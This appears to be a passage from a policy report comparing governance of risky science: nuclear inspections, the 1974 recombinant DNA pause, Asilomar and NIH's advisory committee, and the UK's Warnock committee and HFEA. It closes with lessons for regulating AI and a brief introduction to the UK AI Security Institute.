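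Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says in Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* that the agency's Board and General Conference responded with nearly ten resolutions when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but have met the much larger attacks on Iran with "deadly silence". Iran must still account for its uranium despite the attacks. But the Board has punished a country for shutting out inspectors and has not condemned the bombing of sites under inspection, so other governments have reason to wonder what they gain by letting inspectors in.

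Inspectors' access has depended much more on politics than on the agency's technical credibility, which its defenders say has kept inspectors in place through all these disputes. The credibility itself is better supported. The agency's chemists were right about North Korea's waste, and its staff were right about Niger when larger intelligence services were wrong. Good evidence made the agency harder for governments to ignore, and it probably protected ElBaradei in 2005. But inspectors stayed at North Korea's main nuclear site from 1994 to 2002 because of a deal in which the United States promised fuel oil and new reactors. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled them, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

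## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference and the US advisory committee

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species. They usually put it into a living cell such as a bacterium, which copies the new DNA whenever it divides.

In 1974 some of the biologists who had developed the recombinant DNA technique asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had studied the risks. At their request the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, set up an advisory committee that lasted until 2019. The committee had no inspectors, and no treaty or statute backed its rules. But most American researchers in the field depended on federal grants, which NIH could withdraw.

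### The pause of 1974

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to question an experiment he was planning. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg at first dismissed Pollack's concern, but he abandoned the experiment a few months later after talking to friends.

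Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes the microbiologist Norman Zinder, who recalled that most early researchers in the new field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. By the summer of 1973 researchers in California had moved genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Worried colleagues wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who asked Berg for advice.

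Berg and ten others replied publicly in the journal *Science* on July 26, 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked NIH for an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile research.

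The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause. The physicist Leo Szilard had less success in 1939, as Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, when he asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused, and when papers began to disappear from the journals, Soviet physicists inferred that the subject was important. Berg's group had an easier task because few laboratories could yet do the experiments, most other work could continue, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon decide what came next. The signatories were also giving up their own experiments, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders.

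### Who met at Asilomar, and what they left out

The meeting took place on February 24–27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers mainly invited people who were doing or planning such research, along with some experts on its hazards. Cobb believes Berg largely chose the guests himself. The organisers taped the discussions but asked the academy not to let anyone copy or distribute the tapes.

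Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but none of its members attended the conference. One member later said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, does not seem to have been invited.

The conference's largest omission was biological warfare, a subject on which Meselson would have had a lot to say. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technique for biological warfare, then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. A working group that included a campaigner against biological weapons wanted the conference to call for a treaty against genetically altered organisms for military use,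 but the organisers left this out of their draft. Berg offered a vaguer sentence, that nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available, and most participants accepted it. Five Soviet scientists attended, and their government had already started a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA.

A resolution at Asilomar would probably not have stopped that programme. The organisers also had a practical reason to keep the agenda narrow, since they had less than four days to reach agreement. But many people outside the field had broader worries. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how the public connected recombinant DNA with an older argument about re-engineering human beings, which had little to do with laboratory accidents.

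The organisers drafted a statement by the end of the third day, and participants debated it section by section and voted by a show of hands. A large majority agreed that most of the research could resume with safeguards. The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible, with standards that would start strict and change as knowledge improved. The organisers had also drafted a scheme for monitoring whether laboratories complied, but the participants never discussed it and the organisers cut it from the statement.

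### How the guidelines worked

NIH had formally created its advisory committee in October 1974. In a letter to Berg that December, NIH (1974) explained that it could decide on its own to pay for the conference at once, but had to follow federal law on advisory bodies when setting up a committee. The members first met just after Asilomar and spent more than a year writing detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director in July 1975, issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976, and they took effect that day for NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors.

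Maxine Singer, another of the Asilomar organisers, explained the system to fellow scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). She wrote that a researcher first had to check that an experiment was not on a short list of forbidden ones. The list included work with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or with genes for powerful toxins, and any release of altered organisms into the environment.

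Every permitted experiment received two ratings, one for physical containment and one for biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (an isolated facility with airlocks and showers). In a P3 laboratory, the air pressure was lower than in the rest of the building so that air flowed in. Biological containment depended on the strain of bacteria. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 was a strain so weakened that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and an EK3 strain had also passed tests in animals or people. The committee wanted both kinds of barrier so that one would still hold if the other failed.

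A university biologist who wanted to study a chicken gene might begin with a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all of the bird's DNA and putting the unsorted fragments into bacteria. Nobody knew what every fragment did, so she needed P3 and EK2. If she first purified the fragment she wanted to at least 99 percent, and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes, she could lower one of the two barriers by a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had isolated a line of bacteria from the shotgun experiment and shown that it was harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough. With monkey or human DNA, the shotgun experiment required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so she would have had to find one of the few P4 laboratories.

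The biologist kept the main responsibility and had to describe the hazards and her precautions in her grant application. A biohazard committee at her university inspected the laboratory and certified that it met the standard. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked her judgement along with the rest of the application, and they could refer a disagreement to the advisory committee.

That arrangement depended heavily on the honesty of researchers who were racing to publish. In early 1977, a San Francisco laboratory competing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The public learned about the incident months later from a journalist.

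### A committee that could only advise

In July 1976 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, had fourteen members. Thirteen were scientists or physicians, and one, Emmette Redford, taught public affairs in Texas. Members discussed proposals in open session and voted, but the NIH director made the final decision.

NIH director Fredrickson had a conflict of interest. He wrote in his memoir that he was responsible both for protecting the public and for furthering the research, which was effectively a dual mandate. He took safety seriously, and estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half his time between 1976 and 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, argues in the memoir's foreword that the arrangement worked because grants gave NIH leverage over researchers and the committee met in public. But he thinks there are good theoretical reasons to separate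 oversight from funding in future.

Martin Cline's case shows that NIH could penalise a researcher through grants. In 1980 Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without authorisation. Fredrickson had a group of NIH employees investigate, and NIH then restricted Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. A funder can impose such a penalty on one researcher quickly, but it has less reason to punish a whole field, because it needs to show Congress that the field is succeeding.

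In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary who oversaw NIH, ordered the committee to include more people from outside science. Fourteen new members joined that December, six of whom were not biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that laypeople would not understand the issues, according to the National Library of Medicine. Britain later went much further by putting lay members in charge of licensing embryo research.

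The new members did not cause the delays that the protesters had feared. The original, mostly scientific committee had been slow, partly because the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them. Once a procedure was in place, the guidelines changed about every three months, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983). In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with the *E. coli* strain used in about 80 percent of studies. Experience had revealed no sign of the feared diseases. By about 1982 local committees had taken over most of the remaining oversight. Some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar wanted to abolish the RAC and make the rules voluntary, but Fredrickson and the new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the committee going.

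### Cambridge and the companies

On the day Fredrickson issued the guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened an evening public hearing on recombinant DNA experiments in the city. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there. It had announced a meeting about the project in a newspaper's classified section, but the notice described a plan to "renovate" space and did not mention recombinant DNA. Vellucci found out about the project from an article in the *Boston Phoenix* (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

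The city council halted the riskier research for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including physicians, clerical workers and a former mayor. The board met twice a week that autumn and heard scientists argue on both sides. It recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, set up a city biohazards committee and provided for inspections. Baltimore complained to his university that the city forbade experiments that NIH would have allowed. The Cambridge ordinance contradicts the National Library of Medicine's account, which praises scientists for regulating themselves and states that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

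The ordinance also covered private companies, which NIH could not regulate because it did not fund them. Congress debated bills to close this gap in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans to the RAC, whose members had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets.

Local rules attracted some companies. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, although the rules were stricter there than elsewhere. One executive reasoned that in Cambridge the battle had already "been fought", while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Biogen helped revive the ordinance, which the city had repealed by mistake in 1978, and accepted inspections and fees. The Genetics Institute first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but met 200 alarmed residents there and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

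Scheffler concludes that regulation gave the industry the stability it needed. That is probably true of Cambridge, but both companies also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT. In California, Genentech settled in an industrial suburb partly to avoid demands for regulation, and it did very well there.

### Gene therapy and the end of the committee

With laboratory safety nearly settled, the RAC needed a new task. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics suggested that it review experiments that put new genes into patients, and over the next two years the committee agreed to do so. Its role was advisory, but when it split over the first such trial in 1988, the NIH director refused to go ahead on a divided vote. Steven Rosenberg, the surgeon who led the trial, recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that he found this strange. He supplied more data, and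 two months later the committee approved the trial by 13 votes to none. A lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin then delayed it until May 1989.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviewed these trials and, unlike the RAC, had the legal power to stop them. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. After objections from scientists and others, NIH instead cut it from 25 members to 15 and left the approval of individual trials to the FDA (NIH 1996).

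In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then asked researchers about other trials that used the same type of virus, and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Its guidelines required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. From 2016 the RAC reviewed only unusually novel trials, and in 2019 NIH ended these reviews and replaced the RAC with a committee that advises on new biotechnologies more broadly. The FDA's experts could judge a trial's safety at least as well as the RAC, but they did so in private, so patients and critics lost a place to hear the arguments. Local biosafety committees still operate, and NIH grants still depend on following the guidelines.

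### Did scientists govern themselves well?

Scientists warned of the risks before anyone was hurt, stopped some of their own experiments, and accepted strict rules that they later loosened as evidence came in. Walters estimates that this delayed the research by two or three years at most. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, thought even that was too much. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how he soon regretted signing and campaigned against regulation.

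Other critics object that the scientists put their own freedom first. Berg, quoted in *Trust in Science*, later wrote that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The evidence supports the critics on public participation. Ordinary citizens gained a say because Vellucci and Califano insisted on it, and leading scientists resisted both men. When Cambridge residents got to decide, they allowed most of the research, so the fear of crippling restrictions was exaggerated.

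The safety rules are harder to judge. The organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so the rules never had to contain a very dangerous one. They might have failed to do so, and laxer rules might have led to the same outcome. The case is better evidence that scientists can agree on precautions under uncertainty than that those precautions would have worked.

### What AI writers take from it

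Asilomar is now a standard reference in debates about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the risks of AI, held a conference there in 2017 and drew up a list of principles. In March 2023 it asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training the most powerful AI models for six months. No leading developer is known to have done so. Most of those who signed were asking others to stop, whereas the scientists who signed Berg's letter would have to stop their own work. No one can threaten an AI company with the loss of a research grant, and companies face no similar penalty for breaking their voluntary commitments to governments.

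Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, counts the pause and the conference as a success and suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is widely accessible but could do great harm. His own counterexample gives reason to doubt this. In 2018, when gene editing had become cheap and easy, a Chinese scientist created the first gene-edited babies despite public warnings and his country's regulations, and colleagues who knew did not stop him. The 1974 pause held when only a handful of laboratories had the skill to break it. That situation looks more like frontier AI, which only a few companies can train, than like AI that anyone can download.

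Aidinoff and Kaiser think AI policymakers should study the Cambridge review board instead of Asilomar. They argue that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. On the Cambridge board, residents questioned scientists for months and wrote rules under which an industry then flourished. The board's powers would be harder to copy than its method, because a city can inspect a laboratory within its limits but has much less control over an AI model that runs in another state. A regulator could still give a panel of citizens time, access to rival experts and a decision that matters.

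In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the programme included biological weapons and the use of AI in biology. The kind of containment discussed in 1975 offers little help with AI, because a model that designs toxins can be copied as easily as any other file. The participants produced separate appeals but no common rules. Two months earlier, 38 scientists had issued a warning that more closely resembled Berg's letter. They warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of these scientists had been working towards such cells themselves.

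American policy has meanwhile moved away from leaving such decisions to scientists. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make pathogens more harmful, in countries such as China and Iran. He also ordered them to suspend such research in the United States until the White House had written a new policy. The order still relies on grants for enforcement but makes the penalty harsher, since an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. It also called for a strategy on research without federal money, which Congress had left unregulated in the 1970s. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the White House missed that deadline in September 2025, so scientists had to work out for themselves, or ask their funding agency, which experiments the suspension covered.

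## The UK Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in the womb. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe had developed the method. It also allowed scientists to experiment on living human embryos outside the body, and no British law regulated this research.

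The British government gave the question of embryos to a committee chaired by a philosopher, whereas in the United States scientists had largely written the first rules for recombinant DNA themselves. The committee's report led Parliament to create the HFEA, which began issuing licences in 1991.

### The Warnock committee

In June 1982 the health department telephoned Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher who had led an inquiry into special education, and asked her to chair the committee. She had almost no education in biology, and the department does not seem to have considered anyone else, according to *Infertility*, a chapter of a biography (Graham, 2021). Warnock thought an outsider was the right choice. She told BioNews, in *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, that opponents of embryo research believed doctors and scientists had no regard for morality and would not have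 trusted a committee led by one.

The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists sixteen members. Six were doctors, three worked in law and two were social workers. The others included a professor of theology and the chairman of a Welsh health authority. Anne McLaren, who directed a Medical Research Council unit on mammalian development, was the only embryologist. Officials had proposed the candidates, and Warnock objected to one, a Catholic psychiatrist who gave her "the creeps". The department replaced him with two other doctors. One of them, the Catholic neurologist John Marshall, later signed the strongest dissent.

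McLaren lectured the committee on how an embryo develops at its second meeting, and members relied on her from then on. In 2017 Warnock wrote that the committee could not have produced its report without McLaren and Jeremy Metters, a medical civil servant. A lay chair depends heavily on whoever explains the science, and McLaren wanted the research to continue.

In November 1983, officials gave members of the Warnock committee a tally of the letters received so far: 284 against experiments on embryos, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 8 in favour of IVF. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, found the tally in the department's files. The committee had reason not to treat it as a poll, because people with firm objections are more likely to write. But *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the committee never published its evidence or explained how the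 evidence influenced its recommendations, which is a fair criticism of a process meant to earn public trust.

### Members who could not agree

Some members wanted to begin by asking when life begins. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) says she thought this would settle nothing, because eggs and sperm are also alive and human, yet nobody concludes that the law must protect them. She had the same objection to asking whether an embryo is a person, since law or morality confers that status and examining the embryo cannot reveal it. She made the committee ask instead how people ought to treat an embryo, which let members debate a rule without first agreeing on theology.

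Officials broke this question down further for the November meeting. Franklin describes a paper that listed eleven practical points, such as whether scientists might create embryos for research and who would have to consent. The words "ethical" and "moral" did not appear in it. The committee spent the whole day on the subject, and its secretary, Jenny Croft, told colleagues that it was the most constructive meeting so far. Marshall also praised the way Warnock moved on when members disagreed and came back to the point later. He was surprised at "how far the block had melted away".

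Warnock was less patient about surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for somebody else. She had no professional interest in it but felt strongly about it. According to another member, David Davies, she came into a meeting waving a newspaper story about surrogacy and said, "We can't have this, can we?" The majority recommended making it a crime to run a surrogacy agency, even a non-profit one, or to help arrange a surrogate pregnancy professionally. Davies and Wendy Greengross, a general practitioner, dissented. They wanted the new licensing body to be able to approve non-profit agencies, because desperate couples would otherwise make their own arrangements without medical help or advice. Within months Warnock began to think they were right, and blamed herself for pushing the majority into her view.

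Marshall and the two social workers, Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker, wanted a complete ban on experiments on embryos. They argued that it is wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They also predicted that if scientists could use only the "spare" embryos left over from treatment, doctors would collect more eggs than their patients needed, and "spare" would become a euphemism. Warnock did not accept the argument from potential, because an egg can also become a person under the right conditions. The dissenters had anticipated this reply and wrote that an egg on its own will not develop into a person even in the best environment, but an embryo in a womb may.

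Four other members accepted research on spare embryos but not the creation of embryos for research, so the committee approved creating them by only nine to seven. Half of the sixteen members signed at least one of the three dissents, which the report printed in full.

Warnock thought it was right that the committee was divided. She wrote that a unanimous committee would have been unrepresentative, and that there was no halfway position between allowing controlled embryo research and allowing none. The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells had suggested leaving such inquiries to experts in ethics. Warnock answered that nobody gives up a belief about birth or death because an expert says so, and that people trained in ethics would still disagree.

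### Why fourteen days

The committee admitted in its report that no single stage of an embryo's development matters more than the others. Witnesses had suggested several limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists preferred 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and the British Medical Association preferred 14. People who thought only pain mattered could accept a limit of about three weeks or more.

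The committee chose 14 days, just before most embryos develop the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. An embryo can no longer split into identical twins after that stage, so the number of individuals it will become is not settled until then. McLaren also argued that an embryo could not conceivably feel pain before that point.

Warnock wanted the law to set the limit in days, even though the reasons for it were biological. If the law had named a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have claimed that it was developing slowly, and every case would have needed experts. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote in 2017, and an inspector can check the records. She accepted that the limit could have been a few days different. Privately she had no objection to experiments at any stage, according to a memo by Croft that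 Franklin quotes, but she recognised that public feeling required a limit.

The 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers for three decades. Warnock noted that until 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and most lasted three to five. The rule's long survival is therefore weak evidence that scientists will respect a limit that hinders their work. Warnock saw that opponents could now make this argument, and this was one reason she wanted to keep the rule unchanged for the time being, although scientists had persuaded her that they could learn a surprising amount from two or three more days.

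### Six years without a law

The report came out in July 1984 and met a hostile Parliament. On February 15, 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give a second reading, or approval in principle, to a bill from the MP Enoch Powell (Hansard, 1985). The bill would have allowed embryos outside the body only to help a particular woman have a child, which would have ended embryo research. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had probably destroyed the committee's chance of shaping a comprehensive law.

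Embryo research survived because of parliamentary procedure. Powell's bill had no government backing, so it got only a few hours of debate, which its opponents used up. On June 7 the Labour MP Dennis Skinner spoke at length about a by-election. Powell's ally Andrew Bowden could not propose extra time for the bill until 2.15 p.m., 15 minutes before business ended. Ken Hargreaves, who tried again in 1986, complained in Hansard that a minority was blocking a bill with a huge majority behind it, and the bill did have that majority at the time.

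In March 1985, a month after Powell's success, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It licensed clinics and research projects, and its members normally visited a centre before deciding, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue. The authority cost £82,000 in its first year (Hansard (1986)). It had no legal power over clinics that ignored it, but the council funded research, the college represented the doctors, and people in the field knew that one scandal could revive Powell's ban.

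Scientists also began to campaign. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) traces how testing embryos for inherited disease before putting them in the womb became the campaign's best argument. Powell hated embryo research but approved of this use, which divided his side. He demanded to see actual projects, and work on such tests increased from 1986. Five days before the decisive vote in 1990, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies from tested embryos.

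The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that the government had no collective position on embryo research (Hansard), and it let them vote according to conscience. On April 23, 1990, MPs voted 366 to 195 against an amendment to ban it, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page by The Christian Institute, which opposes such research. Warnock's committee had proposed a rule that MPs could accept, but a majority accepted it only after nearly six years of lobbying, a medical advance and a record of orderly voluntary licensing.

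### What the 1990 Act created

The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence can permit keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act treats as having happened by the end of the fourteenth day, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. Breaking this limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

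The HFEA issues separate licences for treatment, storage and research. A research licence covers one project for up to three years, and the HFEA can grant one only if the project serves a purpose listed in the law and needs human embryos. Every licence names a person responsible for what happens under it. Inspectors visited each centre about once a year at first and now visit at least every two years. The HFEA also writes a code of practice. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the HFEA can consider a breach when deciding whether to change or withdraw a licence.

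The committee had recommended a lay chair and "substantial" lay representation, and Parliament set specific rules for both. Neither the chair nor the deputy may be or have been a doctor, someone who works with embryos, or someone who takes part in decisions to fund embryo research. People from those groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members, so that they can explain the science without being able to outvote the rest. Ministers appoint members for up to three years at a time and can remove them only on limited grounds, such as long absence or unfitness.

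The first chair was Colin Campbell, a lawyer who ran the University of Nottingham. Clarke announced the other members in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology*. They included McLaren, several professors of medicine, a bishop, a rabbi, the actress Penelope Keith and an official of the Bank of England. Six of them came from the voluntary body, so the new regulator started with people who had already inspected clinics.

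Most of the HFEA's income comes from fees that clinics pay for each course of treatment. Ministers must approve these fees, and the government adds a grant. As the committee had recommended, the HFEA does not fund research, so unlike the NIH, it has no programme of its own to protect when it considers an application.

### A licence in Newcastle

Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, and can pass on severe disease to their children. Researchers in Newcastle hoped to prevent this by moving the parents' main genetic material out of an affected fertilised egg and into one with healthy mitochondria. Early studies in mice gave some evidence that the technique could reduce the risk, according to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, by the Newcastle group. But mouse and human embryos differ too much for these results to be enough,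 so the group applied to the HFEA to work with human embryos.

An applicant has to explain the purpose of the project, why it requires human embryos, how many it will use and where they will come from. Outside scientists review the plan, and a licence committee of HFEA members decides. The committee refused to license the Newcastle method because the 1990 Act did not allow researchers to alter the genetic structure of a cell while it was part of an embryo, and the method appeared to do so.

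The group appealed to HFEA members who had played no part in the refusal. In September 2005 those members decided that moving the genetic material from one egg to another did not alter its structure, and granted the licence. If the appeal had failed, the researchers could have gone to the High Court, but only to argue that the HFEA had got the law wrong. The outcome depended on how the members interpreted a few words that Parliament had written before anyone planned such an experiment, so unelected people effectively decided what the Act covered.

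Parliament made the next decision itself. A 2008 Act let ministers make regulations permitting the treatment of patients, if both houses agreed. The HFEA consulted the public and asked a panel of scientists to review the evidence several times. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords agreed. A Newcastle clinic received a treatment licence in 2017, and the HFEA also had to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle group reported the births of eight babies, who showed no sign of mitochondrial disease. The HFEA commented on the births the same day (HFEA's *News and press releases*).

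Twenty years passed between the research licence and that report. A New York doctor was much faster because he completed a similar treatment in Mexico, where he said there were no rules, and a baby was born in April 2016. The British process produced more evidence about safety and a public decision to go ahead, but it could not stop anyone with enough money from going abroad.

### Attempts to merge and abolish it

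Governments have twice tried to abolish the HFEA. The Department of Health's 2006 *Review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* proposed replacing it with a Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos, which would also have regulated organs and other human tissue. A parliamentary committee objected that the merged body would lack expertise, and ministers dropped the idea in 2007. The 2008 Act updated the law and left the HFEA in place.

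In 2010 a new government announced that, to save money, it would abolish the HFEA and divide its work between the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, and a new research regulator. Most respondents to a 2012 public consultation opposed this, and the government dropped the plan in January 2013. Parliament had already given ministers the power to transfer the HFEA's functions, so its legal independence could not have saved it. It survived because enough people outside government thought that no other body could do the job. This is close to Carpenter's explanation of how American bureau chiefs won their autonomy.

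### Too slow, or too close to the clinics?

The MPs who reviewed the Act in 2005 thought its foundations were still sound but found the HFEA and its law "struggling to come to terms with advances in technology", their chairman wrote in Progress Educational Trust's *Science and Technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*. The HFEA's early decisions on "saviour siblings", children selected as embryos to provide matching tissue for a sick brother or sister, support the criticism. It allowed one family to attempt this selection in 2001 but refused another in 2002 because the sick child's disease was not known to be inherited. The second family went to Chicago instead, and the HFEA changed its policy in 2004.

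The HFEA has been quicker with research. According to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats*, Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London made the first application to edit genes in human embryos with CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, in September 2015. The HFEA approved it less than five months later. The law already banned putting the edited embryos into a womb, so the licence committee could decide on the experiment without also settling whether anyone should make gene-edited babies.

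Critics say the HFEA is too close to the clinics, partly because its income rises when they treat more patients. In a lecture that the HFEA publicised, Frank Dobson, a former health secretary, called the British system "the envy of scientists and clinicians in many other countries". A critic might question whether a regulator should want that compliment. But the HFEA has also been too aggressive. In January 2007, on the day of a critical television programme, it searched two London clinics run by Mohamed Taranissi under warrants that the High Court later quashed.

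The HFEA's weakness with clinics has more to do with its limited powers. Private clinics now provide most IVF in Britain, and many sell extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The HFEA can publish ratings of these extras, but it cannot control their price or fine a clinic. It can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or take it away, but closing a clinic hurts patients in the middle of treatment.

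In November 2023 the HFEA asked the government for a wider range of penalties and for ways to adapt the rules to new science without a new Act each time. In January 2025 it recommended how to regulate eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory from other cells, which the 1990 Act did not foresee. Parliament had not overhauled the law by 2026, so the 2008 revision remains the basis of the HFEA's powers. MPs have good reason to hesitate over letting the rules change without a new Act. They accepted embryo research partly because they had set the limits themselves, and a regulator that could change those limits would be harder to trust, a risk that stronger penalties do not carry.

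### Harding's case for a Warnock process for AI

Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the space race, IVF and the internet. Harding was the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, according to BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*. She told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone". She admires the Warnock committee because it brought outsiders into a technical argument and drew clear moral lines. She thinks those lines also helped British science and business, because companies knew what the law would allow.

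The history supports much of this. Warnock wrote that Parliament would never have allowed IVF and stem cell research if the ideas had come from scientists alone. The claim about business is plausible but harder to prove, since IVF also grew quickly in the United States, which has no comparable regulator.

However, embryo research was unusually easy to regulate because it needed human eggs, which only a hospital or clinic could collect, and trained staff in a fixed laboratory. A voluntary body could therefore oversee the whole country for £82,000 a year. Frontier AI models are also trained at a few large, identifiable sites, but an inspector would not know where to look for copies of a model that anyone can download.

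The Warnock committee faced a similar problem with donor insemination, which a woman can do at home without a doctor. It proposed licensing the clinics that offered the service but did not try to ban the practice elsewhere, because enforcing a ban would have meant searching people's homes. In February 2025 the HFEA was still issuing statements about unregulated sperm donation. A licensing law for AI would probably have the same gap, and the consequences would be more serious if a downloaded model could help someone make a weapon.

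Britain could also regulate embryo research without waiting for other countries. The 1984 report said there was a case for an international approach, but that countries should form their own views first. That was reasonable because an embryo in a foreign laboratory posed no danger to anyone in Britain. But an AI model trained in California or Hangzhou can reach British users on the day it is released, and a British licence would cover its sale in Britain but not its training abroad.

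The 14-day rule resembles proposals to regulate AI models above a fixed amount of training computation. Days and computation are both easy to count, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. But a human embryo develops the primitive streak at about the same age now as it did in 1984, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. Parliament could leave the 14-day limit unchanged for decades, but it would have to revise a computing threshold every few years or let the regulator do so, and MPs have been slow to give the HFEA that kind of flexibility.

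A committee like Warnock's would be most useful for questions about values, such as whether companies should sell AI companions to children or whether a court may rely on a model's advice. It could not determine by discussion whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. For that it would quickly need test results, which the UK AI Security Institute now produces. Lawmakers had more time with embryo research. The 1990 Act came twelve years after Louise Brown's birth, and scientists still could not keep an embryo alive for 14 days.

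## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most capable AI models for the British government, often before their developers release them. Ministers set it up in a few months without legislation, and they could close it the same way. By contrast, Parliament argued for nearly six years before it created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

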